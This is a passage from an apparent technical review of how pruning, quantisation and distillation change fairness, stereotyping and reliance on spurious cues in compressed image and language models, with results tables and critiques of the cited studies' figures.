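| Non-blond women | 44.0% | 95.9 | 95.6 | −0.3 |
| Non-blond men | 41.1% | 99.1 | 98.6 | −0.5 |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 80.9 | 73.2 | −7.7 |
| Blond men | 0.85% | 37.4 | 32.1 | −5.3 |

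The 49.5% rise concerns non-blond men, who are not rare at all, and it cost them half a point of accuracy. Blond men did lose 5.3 points, but blond women lost 7.7, although they are about 16 times as common in the training data. Pruning seems mainly to have made the networks miss blond hair, the less common label, in both sexes. The results by age fit the original claim better. Total errors rose by 49% among older men and by 8% among younger men. (The figures for younger and older women simply repeat those for younger and older people of both sexes, so they must be misprints.)

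Quantising the weights to 8 bits lowered average accuracy by only 0.08 points, but it changed the label that most of the networks chose for about 400 images. Hooker and colleagues propose using such images for audits. A developer trains a set of compressed networks and a set of uncompressed ones (they used 30 of each), finds the images on which the two sets disagree most, and has a person inspect them. This requires no group labels, and images with rare attributes were overrepresented among those flagged, so it could help a developer who doesn't know which cue to look for. However, it requires training many networks, and a changed label can be a correction rather than a new mistake.

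Distillation also affects some classes more than others. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou write in their abstract that it significantly affected as many as 41% of classes. That matches their ResNet-18 student at temperature 10, for which 408 of 1,000 ImageNet classes were affected, but their count for a pair of vision transformers was slightly higher, at 426. On CIFAR-100, the count rose from 5 of 100 classes at temperature 2, the number expected by chance, to 22 at temperature 10. These counts include classes that improved, so they measure how widely distillation changes a model, not how much harm it does.

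Their fairness results include improvements, but whether a student counts as fairer than its teacher can depend on the measure. The gender and race gaps given earlier for HateXplain are equalised odds differences, which compare the groups' error rates. Another measure, the demographic parity difference, compares how often the model predicts the positive label for each group, whether or not the prediction is correct. Lower values are better on both measures.

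| Task and attribute | Measure | Teacher | Student alone | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (CelebA), age | Accuracy | 93.1 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| | Equalised odds difference | 4.69 | 6.11 | 4.98 |
| | Demographic parity difference | 9.41 | 10.60 | 8.86 |
| Toxic posts (HateXplain), race | Accuracy | 75.8 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| | Equalised odds difference | 1.13 | 6.41 | 2.99 |
| | Demographic parity difference | 1.64 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

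The CelebA student was distilled at temperature 10 and the HateXplain student at 9. On both tasks, the distilled student was fairer than the student trained without distillation, by both demographic parity and equalised odds. It was also fairer than its teacher by demographic parity, but less fair by equalised odds. Equalised odds is closer to the group accuracies used elsewhere in this literature because it depends on errors. Demographic parity can improve when errors in one group happen to bring its rate of positive predictions closer to another's. Fairness generally improved as the temperature rose to 10, but the trend did not continue at 20 to 40, where the teacher's probabilities are almost uniform.

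### Unequal losses across text shortcuts

In 2021, Du and colleagues ran the most direct test of how compression affects text models' reliance on shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT and several smaller versions in the ordinary way and averaged three runs of each. DistilBERT and MiniLM are six-layer students distilled from BERT on general text. Two other six-layer models had no teacher; one was made from BERT's first six layers and the other was pretrained from scratch. All four have 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 109 million. The table gives BERT's accuracy and each smaller model's difference from it in points. The last column is for BERT with 40% of its weights pruned.

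| Test | BERT | DistilBERT | MiniLM | BERT's first six layers | Six layers from scratch | 40% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −3.4 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| HANS | 59.8 | −8.6 | −8.4 | −8.2 | −7.6 | −5.1 |
| FEVER | 86.2 | −1.7 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Symmetric v1 | 58.9 | −7.0 | −5.5 | −6.3 | −4.2 | −1.7 |
| Symmetric v2 | 64.5 | −4.1 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
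| QQP | 90.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| PAWS-wiki | 48.9 | −0.8 | −2.1 | −2.9 | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| PAWS-qqp | 34.7 | −0.1 | −3.7 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −2.3 |

DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on MNLI and 8.6 on HANS, but only 0.1 on PAWS-qqp. HANS and PAWS both test word overlap, so the type of cue can't explain the difference.

A more likely reason is that BERT had little robustness to lose on PAWS-qqp. Its accuracy there was 34.7% on a task with two possible answers, so it was already following the misleading cue most of the time. The further loss of 0.1 points is less than one of the 677 question pairs, and it doesn't show that robustness survived compression. On HANS, BERT scored 9.8 points above a model that relies only on shared words, and DistilBERT lost nearly nine tenths of that margin.

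Compression can reduce robustness without changing in-distribution accuracy. When Du's group removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, one of the three resulting models still scored 84.2% on MNLI, the same as BERT, but its accuracy on HANS was 53.7%, compared with BERT's 59.8%.

To compare models that differ in both scores, Du's group defined a relative-bias ratio. If A_in is a model's in-distribution accuracy and A_out its out-of-distribution accuracy, its relative gap is

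Δ = (A_in − A_out) / A_in,

and the ratio is

F_bias = Δ_compressed / Δ_BERT.

A value above 1 means the compressed model has a larger relative gap than BERT. On MNLI and HANS, BERT's gap is (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2 = 0.290 and the 40%-pruned model's is (84.0 − 54.7) / 84.0 = 0.349. The ratio is therefore 1.204. The paper reports 1.289 for DistilBERT, but the accuracies in the same table give about 1.304.

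Like the spurious gap, the ratio can improve because a model gets worse at ordinary examples. As pruning increased from 60% to 70%, the ratio improved from 1.266 to 1.249, even though accuracy fell from 52.8% to 52.2% on HANS and from 83.4% to 81.8% on MNLI.

This weakness affects the paper's conclusion that the compression process itself, and not only the smaller size, makes distilled models less robust. Du's group based that conclusion on the ratio averaged over the three tasks, which was 1.159 for DistilBERT and 1.162 for MiniLM, but 1.155 and 1.130 for the two models without a teacher. But all four models scored between 51.2% and 52.2% on HANS, and with three runs each, differences that small could easily be chance. The distilled models have higher ratios on this task largely because they did better on MNLI. Having only six layers seems to account for most of the loss on HANS, much as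 size accounted for most of the loss in Cheng and colleagues' comparison of debiased students. FEVER is less clear, since the model pretrained from scratch beat DistilBERT by 2.8 points on the first symmetric set.

### Smoothing the teacher's predictions

Du's group suspected that compressed models learn easy examples too well. They split MNLI's development set into easy and hard examples, as Gururangan and colleagues had done with SNLI's test set. Accuracy was 16.1 points higher on the easy examples than on the hard ones at 40% pruning, and 22.7 points higher at 85% pruning.

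Their remedy, robust model compression (RMC), makes the teacher's predictions less confident on easy training examples, so that the student learns to make less confident predictions on them too.

1. Prune BERT to five levels between 20% and 85%, and record the loss of each pruned model on every training example.
2. Calculate the variance v_i of the five losses for each example i. A low variance marks the example as easy, because pruning hardly changes how well the model does on it.
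3. Rescale the variance to a difficulty score between a chosen minimum d_min and 1: d_i = d_min + (1 − d_min) · (v_i − v_min) / (v_max − v_min). The minimum was 0.5 for MNLI, 0.3 for FEVER and 0.2 for QQP.
4. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power d_i and rescale them to sum to one. This is the same as giving each example its own temperature, 1/d_i.
5. Train the compressed model with a weight of 0.9 on these smoothed predictions and 0.1 on the true labels.

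Suppose the teacher gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A difficulty of 1 leaves these unchanged, while a difficulty of 0.5 changes them to about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10.

An example that every pruned model gets badly wrong would also have a low variance, so the method could misclassify it as easy. On the development set, the variance matched the easy and hard labels 82.8% of the time.

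The method needs no group labels or list of cues, but it helped much more on some test sets than on others. Below, "ordinary" means fine-tuned on the labels alone, and "distilled" means fine-tuned with the unsmoothed predictions of a fine-tuned BERT.

| Test | BERT | Pruned: ordinary | Pruned: distilled | Pruned: RMC | MiniLM: ordinary | MiniLM: distilled | MiniLM: RMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
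| HANS | 59.8 | 54.7 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 57.8 |
| Symmetric v1 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 61.9 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Symmetric v2 | 64.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| PAWS-wiki | 48.9 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| PAWS-qqp | 34.7 | 32.4 | 33.2 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, RMC raised MiniLM's accuracy by 6.4 points on HANS but by only 0.2 on PAWS-wiki. In-distribution accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points. The pruned model's average relative-bias ratio fell to 0.990, slightly less biased than uncompressed BERT, because its gains on FEVER outweighed results that were still worse than BERT's on HANS and both PAWS sets.

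Estimating each example's difficulty also mattered more for some cues than for others. Smoothing every prediction by the same amount gave the pruned model most of RMC's improvement on the first symmetric set (60.7%, against 61.9% with RMC), but on HANS it brought MiniLM only to 53.8%, against 57.8% with RMC. These experiments used an ordinary BERT as the teacher, so they did not test whether smoothing would also help a student keep what a debiased teacher has learned.

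### Groups that gain from compression

Gee and colleagues found that compression can also raise worst-group accuracy. They applied 18 compression settings to BERT, trained each model with ERM and averaged five seeds. The settings were seven distilled models, four levels of attention-head pruning, three kinds of 8-bit quantisation, and four versions with a vocabulary fitted to the dataset. The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy for some of these settings.

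| Model | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.6 / 64.1 | 93.0 / 52.2 |
| DistilBERT | 80.1 / 58.4 | 92.9 / 50.4 |
| BERT-Tiny (4 million parameters) | 64.9 / 19.3 | 92.0 / 54.3 |
| TinyBERT (six layers) | 85.3 / 72.7 | 92.8 / 52.7 |
| 20% of attention heads pruned | 82.1 / 61.2 | 92.8 / 56.6 |
| Quantised after training, dynamic | 76.7 / 58.5 | 92.5 / 37.0 |
| Quantised after training, static | 78.0 / 57.6 | 92.4 / 35.2 |
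| Quantisation-aware training | 79.4 / 57.3 | 92.5 / 60.2 |

On CivilComments, average accuracy stayed between 92.0% and 93.0% across all 18 settings, while worst-group accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 60.2%. Eleven of the 18 models beat the original BERT on the worst group. On MNLI, where the groups depend on negation words, only two did. One of those two is the same size as BERT, because its only change is a new vocabulary with the same number of entries.

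The other is the six-layer TinyBERT, which had 72.7% worst-group accuracy and also beat BERT on average. Gee's group suspected that its downloadable weights had already been distilled on MNLI, which would give it an unfair advantage. They repeated the published distillation procedure on Wikipedia text, with a different batch size to fit their memory limits, and got 77.8% average accuracy and 54.0% worst-group accuracy. If their suspicion is right, none of the models they actually made smaller beat BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI in a fair comparison.

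The three quantised models' averages on CivilComments differ by 0.1 points, but accounting for the rounding during training gave a worst-group accuracy at least 23 points higher than quantising afterwards. On MNLI, the same method gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of the three, though by about one point at most, so results on one dataset are a poor guide to choosing a method for the other.

Gee's group suggest that BERT overfits CivilComments and that a smaller model generalises better. A simpler possibility is that the compressed models label more comments as toxic. Toxic comments make up about 11% of the test set, and BERT misses around half of the toxic comments in its worst group. In the distilled models, accuracy mostly rose both on toxic comments that mention a demographic identity and on those that don't. A model that relied less on identity mentions should improve mainly where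 that cue misleads, which includes toxic comments without a mention but not toxic comments with one.

Such a shift would barely affect the average. Suppose the 8-point gain from quantisation-aware training applied to all toxic comments. That would raise average accuracy by 0.9 points, and a fall of about 1.5 points on non-toxic comments would then produce the slightly lower average that Gee's group observed. The published averages can't confirm this explanation, but it would also fit Hooker's results. Pruning lowered accuracy on both blond groups in CelebA, where blond is the less common label, and compression often raised it on both toxic groups in CivilComments, where toxic is the less common label. If compression had mainly changed how much the models relied on the cue, groups that share a label would have moved in opposite directions, and they didn't in either case.

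Hooker's conclusion therefore doesn't hold in general. Compression sometimes hurts rare groups and sometimes helps them, depending on the task and method. Gee and colleagues also tested on SCOTUS, a dataset of US Supreme Court opinions, but some groups in the dataset have only three or four test examples.

A further experiment by Gee's group, outside the 18 settings, provides the most relevant evidence on whether different biases can change in opposite directions. The group pruned individual weights instead of whole attention heads. With 40% of the weights removed, MNLI accuracy fell by 0.7 points but worst-group accuracy rose from 64.1% to 67.3%. At 80% pruning the improvement was gone, and worst-group accuracy was 40.3%. Du's group also removed 40% of BERT's weights, and HANS accuracy fell by 5.1 points. On the same task and at the same level of pruning, resistance to negation words therefore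 appears to have improved while resistance to word overlap got worse. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two groups used different pruning procedures and training schedules.

### Stereotypes in compressed language models

Recent studies of larger language models mostly use BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't identify the person being asked about, so the right answer is "unknown". In the others, the text gives the answer, which sometimes contradicts a stereotype. A person's social group works much like a spurious cue, since it may be associated with an answer in the training text but doesn't determine it. The questions are grouped into categories such as age, religion and gender identity, so researchers can report results for each one.

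General ability and stereotyping can both rise after compression. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) quantised Llama 3.1 8B to 4-bit weights with a common method called AWQ. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 63.1% to 64.8%, while the bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 3.8 to 7.0. With the same method, the bias score of Qwen2.5 14B fell from 2.2 to 1.6. A harsher setting that also quantised Llama's activations lowered its bias score to 2.3, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 47.5%, so a lower bias score can result from a large loss of general ability. Marcuzzi and colleagues ran each model once. They report that bias rose significantly for religion and gender in the two ordinary models and for religion in the two reasoning models, but the ranking of the categories stayed largely the same.

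*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) has the most useful figures by category for distillation. Rath trained Gemma 2 2B on the larger Gemma 2 9B's answers to about 52,000 general prompts. As a control, Rath trained the same small model on human-written answers to those prompts. Before either kind of training, the model correctly chose "unknown" for 77% of the ambiguous questions. The table shows how many of those correct answers became stereotyped after training, as a range over three runs.

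| Category | Trained on human answers | Distilled from Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 4.0–8.1% | 10.1–13.0% |
| Gender identity | 5.0–7.7% | 8.5–9.8% |
| Race and ethnicity | 3.1–5.1% | 4.4–8.6% |
| Religion | 2.3–5.2% | 3.1–6.6% |
| Socioeconomic status | 1.9–7.0% | 4.8–5.3% |

Random variation in the answers can't explain these losses. When Rath asked the original model the same questions again with different sampling seeds, only 0.3% of its "unknown" answers changed to stereotyped ones.

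The distilled models lost about twice as many correct answers on age as on socioeconomic status. On questions where the text contradicts a stereotype, their accuracy was 69.1–74.2%, compared with 74.5% before training and 66.9–72.4% for the control. Distillation turned at least 10% of the correct "unknown" answers about age into stereotypes in every run, including the best run, where accuracy on the contradicting questions was almost unchanged. Distillation did more damage than the control in every category and run, except for socioeconomic status in two runs.

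Rath compares the small model with itself before training, not with the 9B teacher, so the figures measure the effect of training on a teacher's answers and not the effect of smaller size. They also depend on the starting model. SmolLM2 1.7B rarely chose "unknown" before distillation, and afterward it lost no more of those answers than random variation would explain. When Rath had distilled versions of that model answer in their own words, they were no more likely to produce a stereotype on questions where they had lost an "unknown" answer than on other questions. The multiple-choice results may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary conversation.

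Distillation can improve overall accuracy while making one bias category worse. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) reports BBQ accuracy for Qwen2.5 32B and for a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Overall accuracy rose from 93% to 96%, and religion improved from 80% to 91%, but age fell from 89% to 87%, the only decline among the 11 categories. Both models have 32 billion parameters, so this is distillation without compression, and a two-point change in one comparison is weak evidence of a pattern.

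A model can give fewer stereotyped answers without becoming fairer, simply by choosing "unknown" more often. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) quantised ten small language models in five ways each. Of the 50 quantised models, 26 gave fewer biased answers than their originals, and 20 of those also chose "unknown" more often when the text gave the answer.

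The largest change was in SmolLM2 1.7B with 8-bit weights and activations. Its accuracy barely changed, from 43.3% to 42.9%, but biased answers fell by 15.1 points. As a share of all questions, correct "unknown" answers rose by 11.3 points and incorrect "unknown" answers by 16.0. Since total accuracy was nearly the same, correct answers that name a person must have fallen by about 11.8 points. The quantised model was therefore better at ambiguous questions but much worse at answerable ones.

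That shift appeared in all 11 categories, but the changes in other models varied by category. In Gemma 3 1B with 4-bit weights, biased answers rose by 3.0 points on questions combining race and socioeconomic status and fell by 1.2 points on those about physical appearance. However, its accuracy fell from 39.4% to 34.8%, close to the score of about 33% expected from guessing, so these changes may partly reflect near-random answers.

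Paxton and colleagues also asked every question with five prompts. The biased-answer rate moved in the same direction under all five for only 14 of the 50 quantised models. For the other 36, a developer who tested a single prompt could have found an increase or a decrease in bias, depending on the wording.

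## Why some robustness is lost and how to find the cause

If a student fails on one bias more often than its debiased teacher, the right repair depends on the cause, and repairs for different causes can conflict. If the teacher is wrong about a group, the student should learn more from that group's true labels. But in Lee and Lee's experiments, the true labels seemed to make the student rely on the biased cue again, which is a reason to learn less from them. Smoothing the teacher's predictions, as Du's group did, addresses overfitting to easy examples and may not help with either problem.

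There is evidence for four other causes. The student may be too small, it may copy its teacher's errors, the teacher may be confident about examples the student can't learn, or the loss may not determine which features the student uses. Most of this evidence comes from models without debiasing, so it is more useful for identifying possible causes in a debiased student than for judging which are common.

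### A student that is too small

A misleading cue is often easier to compute than the features that define the task. For example, detecting blue water is easier than recognizing the shape of a bird's bill, and matching shared words is easier than tracking word order. A small network may represent the cue well and the real feature poorly, in which case training gives the cue more weight.

Abbasi's September 2026 experiment with a shortcut planted in network traffic helps separate this cause from distillation. The models had to tell 102 web services apart, and the planted feature had eight values, so even a correct value only narrowed the choice to about 13 services. The student had about 101,000 parameters, 22 times fewer than the teacher. When the feature was informative for only half the training examples (ρ = 0.5), reliance on it was 0.037 for the teacher, 0.069 for the student trained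 alone and 0.068 for the distilled student. Both students relied on it nearly twice as much as the teacher, as they did at ρ = 0.9.

Distillation slightly reduced reliance on the feature, averaged over ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 1. In a plan fixed before the tests, Abbasi had predicted an increase.

The shortcut experiment tested only one size of student, and that student also differed from the teacher in its arrangement of layers and training length (20 epochs, compared with the teacher's 10). A cleaner control would train a series of students that differ only in width, without a teacher and with the same debiasing method. If robustness to a bias rises steadily with width, the student's size is probably the cause of the loss.

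The obvious fix is a larger student. Weakening the cue in the training data may also help. A better distillation loss is worth trying too, since DeTT's students mostly beat small networks debiased directly. But if a student trained without a teacher is just as weak, the new loss has to add robustness that a network of that size doesn't normally acquire.

### Errors copied from the teacher

Size can't explain the 2.6-point loss that Lukasik and colleagues found on ImageNet's ten worst classes, because teacher and student were both ResNet-34s. The ten worst classes also lost accuracy in the other five pairings of ResNet-18, 34 and 50, by between 0.4 and 3.8 points. The loss didn't grow with the difference in size. A ResNet-18 lost 1.0 point when it learned from a ResNet-50 and 3.8 when it learned from another ResNet-18. (ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so 2.6 points over ten classes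 is equivalent to 13 images.)

To find the reason, Lukasik's group used CIFAR-100-LT, a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. For each test image, they computed the teacher's margin, which is the probability of the true label minus the highest probability of any other label. They sorted the classes by teacher accuracy into ten buckets. In five buckets the average margin was negative, so the teacher tended to be confidently wrong. The student was generally even less accurate than the teacher in those buckets.

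A teacher usually classifies its training images correctly, so the student rarely sees these errors directly. Lukasik's group suggest that a student that learns to match the teacher's probabilities on training images will also generalise like the teacher, including on the classes where the teacher is weak. This explains why a student would copy the teacher's errors, but it explains less clearly why the student would make more errors than the teacher.

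Distillation can also help the worst class. It gained 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.4 on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, so having few examples of a class isn't enough to cause harm. On CIFAR-100-LT, the ten worst classes lost 1.5 points. (One of the paper's tables gives this figure for the single worst class, but the full results show 0% for that class with and without distillation.)

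The proposed repair gives each class its own balance between teacher and labels. For a class y, the weight on the teacher is

α_y = max(0, average of [ p^T_y − (1 / (C − 1)) · Σ_{k≠y} p^T_k ]),

where C is the number of classes and the average runs over held-out examples of class y. The true labels get the remaining weight, 1 − α_y. Because the probabilities sum to one, the bracket equals (C · p^T_y − 1) / (C − 1). With 100 classes, a teacher that gives the true label an average probability of 0.2 gets a weight of about 0.19. The weight reaches zero only at 0.01, which is no better than guessing, so the method usually reduces the teacher's influence on a hard class without removing it.

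| Dataset | Classes averaged | Labels only | Standard distillation | Per-class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | All | 73.3 | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| | Ten worst | 52.1 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | All | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| | Ten worst | 23.6 | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | All | 43.2 | 45.4 | 48.6 |
| | Ten worst | 2.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |

The method recovered most of the loss on ImageNet, but on a long-tailed version of ImageNet it did not help the hundred worst classes. Matching the weights to the right classes mattered. When Lukasik's group shuffled the weights among the classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the ten worst fell from 56.6% to 53.1%. Ignoring the teacher on the hardest tenth of classes gave 55.8%, which differs from 56.6% by no more than the spread between runs.

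Setting the teacher's weight by class is too coarse for most spurious cues. Suppose a CelebA teacher gives "blond" an average probability of 0.9 for blond women and 0.4 for blond men. Men are 5.7% of the blond training images, so the class average is 0.87 and the teacher's weight is 0.74 for both groups. Weights set by group would be 0.8 for the women and zero for the men. Group weights require group labels in both the training and held-out data, and enough held-out examples of the rare group to estimate its weight.

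A developer can test whether a student has copied its teacher's errors by distilling from two teachers that differ only in their random seed and checking whether the student's weak groups change with the teacher. Abbasi used this design to study scores that measure how unfamiliar each piece of traffic looks. Each student's scores shifted towards its own teacher's, by 0.022 and 0.019 in rank correlation. A student trained only on a teacher's top label showed no shift. If groupwise errors spread in the same way, students learn them from the teacher's soft probabilities, and training only on the teacher's top labels should prevent most of them.

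### Confident targets the student cannot learn

Even a teacher that is right can train a student badly if the student lacks the features needed to reach the same answer. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) studies this problem for adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a classifier fail. Its results are about robustness to attacks, not to spurious cues, so they apply to debiased students only by analogy.

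In adversarial distillation, the student learns to match a robust teacher's probabilities on attacked images. A more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. To find out why, Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each student type on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten seeds. For each type, they collected the training images that all 60 models failed to classify robustly. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. The images are therefore not simply corrupt or mislabelled.

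The gradient of the loss shows how these images can harm the student. With two labels, it equals p − q, where p is the student's probability for the true label and q is the teacher's. A student with no usable feature for an image starts near p = 0.5. If the teacher is also undecided, at q = 0.5, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from that image. If the teacher is certain, at q = 1, the gradient is −0.5, and training keeps pushing p up until the student becomes confident, which it can only do by fitting noise specific to that image.

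Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer student that can't respond to one of two genuine features. The student's error under attack tends to zero if the teacher is uncertain about inputs containing only the feature the student can't respond to. If the teacher is confident, the error stays at about one half or more, even though the student has learned the other feature.

Experiments on real images gave the same result. Replacing up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones reduced robustness in students of a confident teacher but not in students of an uncertain one. Averaged over five distillation methods, student accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, was 40.7% with a confident teacher and 50.6% with an uncertain one. Accuracy on unaltered images was 84.3% and 85.1%, so testing on those images alone would have shown little difference. The two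 teachers also differ in architecture and training, so the experiment with replaced images is better evidence of cause.

The suggested fix is to choose a teacher by the entropy of its predictions, −Σ_k p_k · log p_k, on images that one small reference model fails to learn. The entropy is zero when the teacher assigns all probability to one class and 2.30 when it assigns equal probability to ten classes. The confident teacher averaged 0.06 and the uncertain one 1.88.

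The same pressure could do more harm when the student has a spurious cue available. A network that can't make out a bird's bill, but has to be 99% sure of the species, can use the background instead of memorising each image. This would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that distillation hurt the image students more when the teacher was larger than the student, but Lee and Chung don't test this explanation.

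A suitable control would soften the teacher's probabilities only on training examples that the small network can't learn by itself, and compare the result with softening the same number of random examples. This is risky for a debiased model because the examples a small network gets wrong are often those where the cue misleads, and softening them removes the evidence against the cue. Just Train Twice and DeTT instead give such examples more weight. Before softening anything, a developer should count how many of the selected examples come from the rare groups.

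### Matching outputs without matching features

Suppose a real feature a and a cue b are each +1 or −1 and always agree in the distillation data. The teacher's score is 3a. A student can match it with zero loss by computing 3a, 3b or 1.5a + 1.5b. When a is +1 and b switches to −1, the three students' scores are 3, −3 and 0. The students that learned to read digits instead of recognising wading birds are a real example of reliance on a cue.

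The direct remedy is to break the agreement between a and b in the data. Kannangara and Dutta (2026) do this for language models in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* by paraphrasing the training text. They also reduce the teacher's influence where its answers depend on the wording.

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes five paraphrases of each training example, intended to keep its meaning and label but change features such as tone, sentence structure and length.
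2. The teacher processes all six versions. D_i is the average disagreement between its predictions, taken over every pair of versions of example i.
3. Each example gets the weight w_i = exp(−D_i / τ), rescaled so that the weights in a batch average one. Here τ controls how sharply disagreement lowers the weight.
4. The student trains on every version. The weight multiplies the distillation term but not the true-label term.

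They call this invariance-weighted distillation and tested it on two pairs of models, distilling DeBERTa-v3-base into DeBERTa-v3-xsmall (about 71 million parameters) and Qwen2.5 1.5B into Qwen2.5 0.5B. The table compares this method with ordinary distillation on the original and the paraphrased text. The question-answering scores are F1.

| Student and test | Original text | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and weights |
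|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 82.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| DeBERTa, HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| DeBERTa, SQuAD-v2 (in-distribution questions) | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| DeBERTa, Natural Questions (out-of-distribution) | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen, MNLI | 81.9 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen, HANS | 51.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 |

For DeBERTa, paraphrasing accounts for nearly all of the gain on HANS. The weights add half a point, which is less than the spread between seeds. This small effect isn't surprising, because the weights were close to uniform, with an effective sample size of 95% or more. Another of the paper's tables gives 56.3% on HANS for what appears to be the same DeBERTa setting, and this discrepancy is far larger than the effect of the weights. The weights seem to help Qwen more, but with a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

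Part of the gain from paraphrasing may come simply from having more text. With the full method, DeBERTa's HANS score rose from 52.0% with 5,000 training examples to 68.2% with 50,000. A fair control would add the same number of new, ordinary examples. Paraphrasing also lowered F1 on SQuAD-v2 by about 19 points. Kannangara and Dutta think the paraphrases moved the training data too far from the original questions.

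A more basic limitation is that the weights can favor a consistent bias. A teacher that predicts "contradiction" whenever it sees "never" will give the same answer to every paraphrase that keeps "never", and so gets a high weight for consistency. The proof that weighting reduces spurious learning assumes that the teacher's spurious variation averages to zero and is not a systematic bias of the dataset, so it does not cover the kind of cue this literature mostly studies.

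In *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, Raza, Tariq and Son (2026) change the student's features directly. They assume that a network learns shortcuts early and relies on them less later. They save the teacher after 15% of its training and again at the end. For each image, they subtract the final teacher's features from the early teacher's to get Δh. They find the four directions in which Δh is largest across a batch. One added loss term penalises student features that point along those directions. Another pulls the student's features towards the final teacher's and away from the early teacher's.

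The method had higher accuracy than standard distillation on 12 of 13 pairs of image models. The gains were modest, at 0.3 points for ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 for WRN-40-2 to ShuffleNet-V2. Average error on corrupted images, scaled to a reference model, fell from 86.9 to 86.1 for WRN-40-2 to ShuffleNet-V2 but rose from 93.7 to 94.2 for WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2.

ResNet-8×4 was the exception on accuracy. It has about a sixth of its teacher's parameters and scored 73.1%, compared with 73.3% for standard distillation. Raza and colleagues suggest that such a small network needs some simple cues to classify images at all. This is plausible, but a 0.2-point difference is weak evidence for it.

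Their main tests don't involve labelled spurious cues, so they can't show whether the suppressed directions represent shortcuts. The student's features did point away from Δh, with an average cosine of −0.36 compared with 0.00 for standard distillation, but the training objective directly rewards this. An experiment meant to show that the early teacher matters doesn't settle the question either, because its control is supposed to use other images in place of the early teacher, but has scores identical to those for standard distillation. Running the method on Waterbirds or UrbanCars, a dataset described below, would be a much better test.

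Training the student to match the teacher's internal features is another option, but it doesn't guarantee that useful properties transfer. In an exploratory test, Abbasi trained a student to reproduce which inputs the teacher's features treated as similar. The student's ability to detect unfamiliar traffic from its features improved by 0.014, with a margin of error that included zero, while a student that matched the same teacher's outputs improved by 0.078. Abbasi hadn't tuned the strength of feature matching, so the result is tentative. Comparing layers or circuits, as Cheng's group did, can't establish why robustness was lost.

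The more informative control is to edit the cue in the distillation examples, run the teacher on the edited examples, and train the student on the teacher's outputs. If this restores robustness to the cue and training on the same number of new, unedited examples does not, the original data didn't prevent the student from relying on the cue.

### How one repair can strengthen another cue

A simple model in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) helps explain why biases respond differently to the same change. It gives each feature a strength, which is s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) for a cue that agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training examples. The total for a group is the strength of the real feature, plus the strengths of the cues that point to the right label, minus the strengths of the cues that mislead. The classifier is right about the group if this total is positive.

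In one of Alavi's datasets, the background agrees with the kind of bird 95% of the time and a watermark agrees 90% of the time, which gives strengths of about 2.9 and 2.2. Alavi doesn't model compression, but a lower strength for the real feature can stand in for a smaller network. Here it is 3.0 for the large model and 0.5 for the small one (both invented):

| Misleading cue | Large model | Small model | Small model after removing reliance on background |
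|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.3 | −0.2 | 2.7 |
| Watermark only | 3.7 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Both | −2.1 | −4.6 | −1.7 |

Making the real feature weaker lowers every total by the same amount, but only the group with a misleading background changes from right to wrong. Removing reliance on the background makes that group right again but makes the group with a misleading watermark wrong, because the background had outweighed the watermark there. The lowest total still rises, from −4.6 to −1.7. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it lowers accuracy for some groups.

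Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) had already found this effect in practice in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting each car onto an urban or country background, next to another object such as a fire plug or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as hatchbacks, from country ones, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car type in 95% of the training images, and neither matches in only 0.25%. The accuracies below are calculated from the published averages and gaps.

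| Training | In-distribution average | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
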